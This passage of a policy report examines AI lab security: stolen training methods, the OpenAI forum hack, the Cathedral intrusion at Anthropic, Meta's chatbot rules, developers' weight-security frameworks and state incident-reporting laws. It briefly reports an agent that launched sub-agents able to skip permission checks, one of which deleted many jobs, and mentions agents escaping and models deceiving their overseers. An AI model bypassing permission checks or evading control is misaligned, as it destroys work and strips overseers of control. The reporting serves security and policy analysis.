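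By the same calculation, Aschenbrenner's larger numbers require years of secret progress. He assumed that algorithms alone made computing power go about 3.2 times further each year, so a tenfold advantage takes two years and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He did expect American labs to be years ahead. But if their real lead in methods is closer to six months, the secrets have the same effect as multiplying their computing power by about 1.7, less than the threefold effect he attributed to export controls.

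Even 1.7 overstates what a thief would gain, since nobody is likely to steal every method at once or make them all work immediately. The figure also doesn't apply directly to Ding's files, because it measures how much less computation a model needs, while his documents could have helped someone get more computation out of their chips.

The answer is completely different for a criminal group without a training cluster. Multiplying its computing power by 1.7 would not help, because it has none to multiply. If it rented hardware to run stolen weights for a single cyberattack, it would hardly care that an equally good model might be free in four months.

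A longer gap between closed and open-weight models would make stolen weights valuable for longer, though it might also mean that the leading lab had more secret methods worth stealing. Aschenbrenner's scenario would change the comparison most, because if the stolen model could do much of a researcher's work, the thief could use it to look for new methods. The lab would then lose much of the benefit of protecting its research notes.

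## Exposed internal documents: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Ding took formal design documents, but a lab's staff also discuss their methods in forums, chat messages and meetings. Outsiders have gained access to such conversations at least twice, at OpenAI in 2023 and at Anthropic in 2026. Two other disclosures, an unfinished announcement from Anthropic and a set of rules for Meta's chatbots, contained very little technical know-how, but the Meta rules caused a bigger political reaction than either intrusion.

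### A staff forum at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that made the breach public, relies on two anonymous people who knew about the incident. They said the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

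Nobody has published the stolen messages. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to reveal the model's size or how it had trained it, so the forum may well have contained some of this information. But "details about the design" could mean anything from usable instructions for building a model to a few remarks about a slow experiment. Nobody appears to have traced a competitor's progress to the theft.

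At a company meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion, and they also told the board of directors, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person without links to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security.

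The first reason holds only if personal data is all that is worth stealing, and a competitor might value OpenAI's methods far more than its customer list. The second depends on how sure the executives could be of the hacker's identity, which the FBI might have helped them check. Even a hacker who was acting alone could have sold the material to a government later.

In the company's defence, the models of that time were not very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that Anthropic's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. But she was assessing finished models, and stolen methods can help someone build new ones.

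The intrusion prompted Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, to send the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation".

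In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. Without the document, outsiders can't judge whether he gave away anything important. He and OpenAI evidently disagreed about how secret an internal document has to be.

OpenAI chose not to disclose the intrusion publicly. The public learned of it in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, because two people told a newspaper.

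### Slack messages at Anthropic

In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's office systems. Its founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's now-defunct cost-cutting office. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Cathedral then had AI agents look for flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic uses, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

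The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, which lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the things its agents could reach. Some of the Slack messages were about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records. In the statements that news outlets quoted, Anthropic did not mention Slack, so the claim about Slack rests on Cathedral's draft.

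Anthropic also said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the weights. This is only partly reassuring, because a researcher can explain a new technique in three or four messages without attaching any code. Neither company has disclosed how many messages Cathedral could read or whether any described a method. The newsletter thezvi called this the "scariest hack" of the week and wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic build mainly on Slack. If that is right, much of Anthropic's research must pass through Slack.

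Anthropic noticed Cathedral's access on 10 October, two days after Cathedral got in, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고"*. The company said that it cut off the access "the same day". Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it.

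Cathedral said its findings were a warning that ordinary office software can endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

Anthropic and Cathedral each have something to gain from their version of events. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the American government and to companies, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) says a frightening report is its best marketing. Infobae puts Cathedral's value at $1.4 billion, but TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* mistakenly gives that figure as Anthropic's value.

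The most independent view comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Cognition, who reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something big. He said outside programs connected to internal systems are a problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have handled them much better.

Infobae compares an AI lab to two companies. One builds the model under tight security, and the other pays salaries, sells licences and chats on Slack, using the same tools as any ordinary business. The comparison explains why Cathedral's agents succeeded where its direct attempts had failed. But researchers belong to both companies, and when they discuss a model on Slack, they move some of the protected information into the less secure one.

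### Whom to approach and how to fool them

The salaries and job offers expose private information about Anthropic's employees, who had no say in how the company stored it. They would also help a competitor or an intelligence service recruit someone. An offer letter shows what a person accepted, and meeting transcripts may show who works on what and who is unhappy. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources, so a spreadsheet with no technical content may still help someone steal a method.

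Customers face the separate risk of fraud. 서 and 최 report that Cathedral's access exposed about 100 accounts of South Korean companies that use Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for large organisations. The records included names, email addresses, account numbers, price plans, and usage and spending figures. A fraudster could write to one of these people as Anthropic's billing department and mention the right plan and roughly the right bill. In *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'* (최, 2026), an employee of a company that uses the service says firms need to check their defences against such messages.

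There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this. Cathedral confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data and would not use it. This assurance has some value because Cathedral is identifiable and has a reputation to lose. OpenAI could hardly have asked for the same assurance from an unknown hacker in 2023.

Anthropic told its customers on 7 November, four weeks after it noticed the intrusion. South Korea's privacy regulator is formally investigating how the leak happened, how much data it exposed and whether Anthropic broke privacy law. Anthropic took 21 days to report the matter to the regulator, although the legal limit is normally 72 hours, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*.

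Internal information can also help an intruder find a target. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos reportedly guessed its location from stolen information about Anthropic's past practices. Most employees would not think of a naming convention as a secret. A company that learns of the leak in time can change the names, much as it can replace a password.

### An announcement that came out early

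In late March 2026, days before the Claude Code leak, Fortune discovered that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible. According to a post by the digital agency Digital Applied, Anthropic had misconfigured its content management system, the software it uses to publish its website. The files belonged to Anthropic's blog but had never appeared on it. Many were probably images and other parts of web pages, which makes the number less alarming.

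The most important file was a draft announcement of Mythos. Nolan reports that Anthropic described the model as larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, its best model until then, and warned that it posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Fortune also found details of a private retreat for the heads of European companies. These details were unrelated to AI but could matter for the guests' security.

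Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the day after Fortune's first report. Investors may have feared that Mythos would do work those companies charge for, or that attackers with a similar model would get past their products. One day's fall is hard to attribute to one piece of news, but the blog post may have affected the value of companies that had no part in writing it, even though it contained no passwords or code.

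Anthropic was going to publish most of this information anyway. It announced Mythos on 7 April, 12 days after Fortune's report, so competitors gained little advance notice and still did not know how to build the model. The notice was more useful to investors, because stock prices can move a lot in 12 days. The files were also accessible before Fortune wrote about them, and anyone who found them earlier could have traded on what they read. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

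Nolan considered the leak of Claude Code's source potentially more damaging to Anthropic than the leak of the draft. This seems right, since engineers could study the code for months, but the draft might have done more harm to shareholders in the cybersecurity companies.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It contained more than 200 pages of rules for the employees and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people, and write false claims about a public figure as long as it added that they were untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

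Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistakes that conflicted with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Senator Hawley, who had questioned Meta about LLaMA two years earlier, opened an inquiry the next day and demanded drafts of the rules and the names of the people responsible for them. Later in August, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them accountable for harm to children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested the effects of their chatbots on young people. Officials were already worried about other companies' chatbots, so the commission might have acted without the leak.

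By the end of August, Meta had said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide and self-harm with them. In October, it announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

Meta's internal rules showed that employees had considered romantic chatbot replies to children and approved them. Testing alone could not have established this, because if someone posing as a child had published such a reply, Meta could have called it a malfunction. The rules did not show how often the chatbots gave such replies to real children.

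Competitors learned little from the document, and it exposed no customers. The leak harmed Meta mainly by embarrassing it and forcing it to answer officials' questions, but it did not necessarily harm anyone else. Most people would consider the change in the rules an improvement.

### Why the label says so little

The four disclosures did very different kinds of harm, as the table shows.

| | OpenAI forum, 2023 | Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Anthropic's drafts, March 2026 | Anthropic's office systems, October 2026 |
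|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a method | Probably to some extent | Hardly | Hardly | Possibly, in Slack messages |
| Helps an intruder or fraudster | Possibly | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, through contacts and account details |
| Moves markets | No known effect | No known effect | Cybersecurity shares fell | No known effect |
| Exposes private people | Not as far as anyone has reported | No | Guests of a private event, to some extent | Employees and customers' staff |
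| Embarrasses the company | Yes, a year later | Severely | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit to the public | Late news of weak security | Safer rules for children | Slightly earlier news of Mythos | A warning about common office software |

A company could truthfully describe all four as leaks of internal documents, but a reader would learn almost nothing from that about how serious they were. The number of files isn't a good measure of seriousness either. Suppose a lab loses a folder with 500 drafts of a launch announcement, a list of the launch team's home addresses and a single page explaining how it trained the model. The drafts become worthless on launch day. The page could save a well-equipped competitor money on every model it trains until the method goes out of date, and the addresses could endanger people for as long as they live there.

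A folder is quite likely to mix sensitive and harmless documents, because employees sort files by project more often than by how dangerous they are. Whoever writes a model's launch announcement needs to know what is new about it, so a researcher puts a technical summary in the same folder. A transcript of the planning meeting may include both the launch date and ten minutes of discussion about why an experiment worked. If the company then gives the whole folder to an outside agency or connects it to a sales program, the technical details get only the protection meant for the least valuable files.

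An investigator therefore has to read the files. Searching for the names of secret projects will find only some of the technical material, because an employee can describe a method without naming it. The investigator also needs to know who saw the files and whether the company can still change any of the exposed details, such as a password, a codename or the date of an event.

A company's first statement is a poor substitute for reading the exposed documents. Executives usually have to speak before anyone has read everything, and they tend to mention the assets that are safe. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached the weights, and OpenAI's executives noted that the hacker had taken no customer data. Even if both statements are true, the outsider in either case may have learned something valuable about training a model.

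### The case for disclosure and the case for secrecy

Sometimes employees expose documents on purpose because they believe the public is in danger. Reuters did not say who had supplied Meta's rules, so outsiders can't be sure this was whistleblowing, but the case shows what whistleblowing can achieve. Meta had approved the rules through its normal procedures, so an employee who complained internally would have been complaining to some of the people who had approved them. Meta removed the worst rules only when a reporter asked about them.

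OpenAI's decision in 2023 not to report an intrusion supports a weaker form of the same argument. Its executives alone judged that the intrusion was not important enough, and they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. They may have been right, but no one outside the company could check.

There are also good reasons to keep internal documents secret. A leaked safety report may show criminals exactly how to get past a safeguard. Employees named or quoted in a document may have done nothing wrong. Staff who expect every memo to leak may discuss their worst fears by phone instead of writing them down, which would leave less evidence for regulators and reporters. Leakers also choose which pages to pass on, and although Meta could respond publicly to the rules Reuters quoted, individual employees often can't respond to what is leaked about them.

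A whistleblower can avoid much of this conflict by revealing only what the public needs to know. The rule about children can be stated in one sentence, and exposing it did not require publishing the technical details of Meta's models. A complaint about weak security is harder to limit in this way, because the evidence that a lab is vulnerable may also help an intruder.

### How protected reporting works

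A protected reporting channel lets an employee give secrets to someone who can investigate them, and the employer may not punish the employee for it. The investigator can then see all the evidence without it reaching competitors or criminals.

American law already has such a provision in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Ding could not have used this defence, since he copied Google's files for himself. An employee who sends the same files to a newspaper can't rely on it either.

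Much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law, as 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets when criticising a company in public, but asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped contract terms under which former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

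California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, adopts part of this. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform their directors about the reports at least quarterly.

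The act sets a high threshold for such a risk, roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about Meta's rules for conversations with children would probably not have qualified, though other laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. A researcher on an unrelated team who read something alarming on Slack might not qualify either.

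The European Union protects a wider group, including some people who go to the press. Under its whistleblower directive, people may make a breach of the law public if they have reported it to the authorities and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They may do so at once if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. Since August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The deadlines give the authorities a reason to act and the company a chance to correct the problem before its documents are published.

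How well a reporting channel works depends on who receives the report. Aschenbrenner took his complaint about security to OpenAI's board, which had already heard about the intrusion from the executives whose judgement he was questioning. Anonymity may not protect the sender if, for example, only five people had the document. A regulator is less likely to know the sender or to side with the executives, but it then has to keep its own copy of the lab's secrets safe.

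## What the developers' own policies protect

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do before it builds or releases such a model. The security commitments in these frameworks are mostly about model weights. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

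### What Anthropic promises

Since February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company will do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The latest version has been in force since 8 July. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

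Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which apply to models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, the company wrote that the weights of such models should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft.

"Most attackers" means criminal gangs, hacktivists (who break into computers for a political cause) and companies spying on a competitor. Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with the resources of a state, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, so the term includes ordinary engineers with the right permissions.

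Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. It thinks developers will probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or one that could automate AI research. Security at that level, the fourth of RAND's five, should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states. If the model could automate AI research, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and the controls should apply to the chief executive too. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. For a model that could help design new biological weapons, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses.

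In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, which should protect both the weights and the training process. But in the same document, it says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its models may therefore gain the abilities for which it recommends SL4 before it finishes these improvements, and it does not claim that the improvements will bring it to SL4.

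### What the other developers promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas must have stronger security controls, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The framework lists practices such as layered defences, restricted access and audits. It doesn't give a RAND security level or name a class of attacker that the defences should stop, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

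Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability. It recommends roughly level two for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or weapons of mass destruction, level three for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level four for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the industry and says that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers do.

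Meta publishes some of its models' weights on purpose, so its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is partly about which models to withhold. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta limits access to a core research team and protects the model against hacking and exfiltration. If the model would make such an attack possible for the first time, Meta stops development and allows only a few experts access, but it promises to protect the model against hacking and exfiltration only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

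In August 2025, xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information. That term may cover more than weights. xAI did not make the claim conditional on what its models could do.

The table gives the year of each version, since companies revise these documents often.

| Developer | Asset named | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out | What triggers stronger security | Comparable promise for methods, agent code or documents |
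|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Weights | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | States that target it, groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to systems that process weights | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | None, though its goals and non-binding plans mention training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The model | Not specified | Not specified | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | None |
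| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weights | Depends on the RAND level | Anyone stronger than that level allows for | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation (level two), faster AI research (three), automated AI research (four) | None |
| Meta, 2025 | The model | Not specified | Not specified | Significant help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | None |
| xAI, 2025 | Critical model information | Motivated attackers without state backing | States, by implication | None stated | Unclear |

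### Why security depends on what a model can do

A stolen model threatens the public only if it can do something dangerous, so developers concentrate their security on their most capable models. In February, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's policy asks developers to show that small groups will not become much more dangerous "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the ways customers reach the model, such as an app. The policy includes theft because a thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's other safeguards. Blocking one route achieves little if the same people can use the other.

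In May 2025, Anthropic used similar reasoning to narrow its promise, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that a weapons catastrophe was most likely if large numbers of people had an unguarded model, and that this would more probably happen through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, than through theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk.

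The LLaMA leak is good evidence against this argument. One person with the files gave everyone an unguarded model by sharing them, and an employee who stole Claude's weights could do the same. Unlike a jailbreak, such a leak would be impossible to fix.

Timing is another difficulty. A developer usually tests a model's abilities after much of the training is finished, when there are already weights to steal. If stronger security takes years to build, the developer has to predict what its models will be able to do and start building before it has the test results.

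### Methods that companies protect without a promise

The frameworks make no clear commitment on training code or algorithmic insights like the one they make on weights. One reason may be that a developer cannot test a training method for dangerous abilities the way it tests a model. The method may be harmless until someone with enough chips uses it, and the danger then depends on what they build. The frameworks also make no similar commitment on agent code or internal documents, so the Claude Code leak did not break any commitment in Anthropic's policy.

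Companies still have good commercial reasons to protect their methods, because they lose money if a competitor steals them. But if someone uses stolen weights to make a weapon, most of the victims will be other people, so a company that considered only its own losses might spend too little on protecting weights. This makes a public commitment more useful for weights than for methods. A company may also prefer not to publish commitments about its methods because they could reveal which methods it values most.

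OpenAI has taken extensive security measures since the summer of 2024 without such a commitment. Babel's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report from July 2025, describes "tenting", a practice that limited how many employees could learn about new algorithms. Staff working on o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet and put fingerprint readers on some doors. To protect its weights, it blocked any internet connection it had not specifically approved.

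OpenAI sped up this work after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. Its motive seems to have been commercial, since it believed DeepSeek had improperly copied its models. But the measures left gaps that let three researchers get into OpenAI's internal code in 2026.

Anthropic has at least mentioned methods in public. Its policy page still describes the security measures the company was planning in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It intended to restrict access to sensitive data "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are the settings for a training run). It also planned to monitor access to weights and "high value IP", and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder who tried to copy them. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, but it evidently thought methods needed protecting, even though its formal standard was about weights.

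In October 2026, thezvi reported that OpenAI was trying to secure the environment in which it trains its most advanced models. This could protect the code, the data and the unfinished weights, since a training run brings all three together. OpenAI may also be doing this partly to contain its own models, since the Hugging Face break-in showed that it has to prevent its agents from escaping as well as guard against theft.

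### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on rud.is, explains that the report of 14 August 2026 again excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers Anthropic aims to stop, along with governments that can combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, including itself, could currently stop such attackers.

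Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is using more data centres from different suppliers, some with better security than others, and models are improving faster than defences. As developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison. A company that gets better at stopping distillers may therefore have to spend more on protecting its weights.

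The August report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic had published the same ten in February, with a redaction marked on only one. In August, it removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Anthropic has good reason to hide its weaknesses from thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the second-approval rule has many exceptions.

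A developer can lose control of who uses a model even if it keeps the weights safe. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block biological weapons requests were not running on this route. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights. This may be the same incident as the Discord group's access to Mythos. If so, Anthropic has published some findings about it after all.

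Anthropic also could not see everything its own staff and AI agents were doing. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". AI models would search these records for signs of theft or sabotage by employees or other models. In one case from the August report, an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could skip the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

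Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. When it wrote the report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computers.

### The Financial Times rating

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, citing two people familiar with the matter. Newmoney's Greek summary of the report points out that this is an estimate of how well the companies could resist an attack. It does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

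The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices and is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," she said, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). Anthropic's own documents support her to some extent. RAND's third level should withstand insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company does not fully meet it if its policy excludes insiders with access to its weights from the threats it covers.

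Both companies replied. Newsit, another Greek outlet, reports that Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state attackers. Anthropic also called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that required companies and the government to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which used AI. In Newsit's account, neither company disputed the rating.

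The assessments behind the rating are not public, and the two people who described them are anonymous, so readers cannot tell who carried them out, when, or whether the assessors tried to break in or only interviewed staff. RAND wrote the scale, but nobody has reported that it rated the companies. RAND (2024) meant its levels as guidelines for developers and warned against treating them as requirements. The rating also covers only weights. In 2026, RAND published a similar five-level scale for algorithmic insights, but nobody appears to have published a rating of either company on it.

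This omission matters because the US National Security Agency also warned that week, on 2 December, that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, the agency feared that a hostile state could steal the discoveries, or make them itself, and then read large amounts of sensitive Western data.

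A spy would not need a model's weights to steal a discovery that might fit in a few pages of mathematics. A developer could meet every commitment on weights in its framework and still have the discovery stolen.

### What stronger security would cost

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She accepted that this would slow work on models and have a real economic cost. A company that took these steps alone might fall behind its competitors, which is also Anthropic's reason for not promising SL4 by itself.

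In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and run real work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It also planned to put some of the systems that run its finished models into isolated environments soon. It has not published how much slower the work was, so outsiders can't judge whether its doubts were justified.

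Restricting access could also hinder safety research. Researchers who want to know whether a model has dangerous goals may need to study its internal calculations, and outside evaluators need more access than ordinary customers. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, which means letting more people in while trying to restrict access.

In July, Anthropic also stopped promising its complete risk reports to all regular staff. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with minimal redactions. This protects sensitive details, but fewer employees can check the full reasoning behind the company's decisions.

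The main reply to this objection is that some useful measures need not slow research much. In 2024, RAND thought developers could take several important steps within a year: keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people use those systems, hire outsiders to test the defences and set up programmes against insider threats. Few researchers would notice a limit on how much data can leave the servers. Anthropic's 2024 plans included tools to let researchers work without direct access to weights.

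Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It resembles the check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed against smuggling weights out in a model's answers, though Anthropic mainly wants to ensure that nobody has tampered with the output. While developing the prototype, Anthropic added digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which suggests that at least part of the system is practical at full scale.

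These cheaper measures would stop many thieves, but probably not a state that could recruit an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery. The expensive measures may also become harder to add later. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. One of its authors warned that companies could end up with dozens of data centres that they could never make secure enough. Gladstone had also heard of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property, but did not name the company. Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals in October 2026, as it was building more of its own.

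## Which leaks the law counts as incidents

California and the European Union already require large AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three also require developers to protect some of their assets. The two duties cover different things, so a company may have to protect an asset without having to report its loss.

### California: weights, but only after an injury

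California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report.

Only one of the law's four kinds of incident involves the loss of an asset. It is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". The other three are harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

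A developer has to report deception even if no one has been harmed, but the rule on weights applies only if someone is injured, and financial harm doesn't count. If a gang used stolen weights to empty people's bank accounts, the developer would have to report it only if the damage exceeded $1 billion and the case met the act's other conditions for a catastrophe.

The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the act's definition of an incident. The act therefore seems to impose no duty to warn anyone on a developer that discovers its weights have been stolen and fears the thief is about to use them in an attack.

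The injury requirement is also weak in practice, because a developer may never learn that a stolen copy helped someone plan an attack, and so may never know that it had an incident to report.

The duty to protect weights is broader because it doesn't depend on harm. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The act doesn't define "unreleased", but the term presumably includes the weights of a model like Claude, which customers can use but not download. The act also sets no minimum level of security, so a company that honestly described weak protections might comply.

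The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that lost its weights because it ignored its own security rules could therefore owe a penalty for ignoring them but have no duty to report the loss.

Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not hear about it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

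### New York: a shorter deadline and a narrower definition than planned

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

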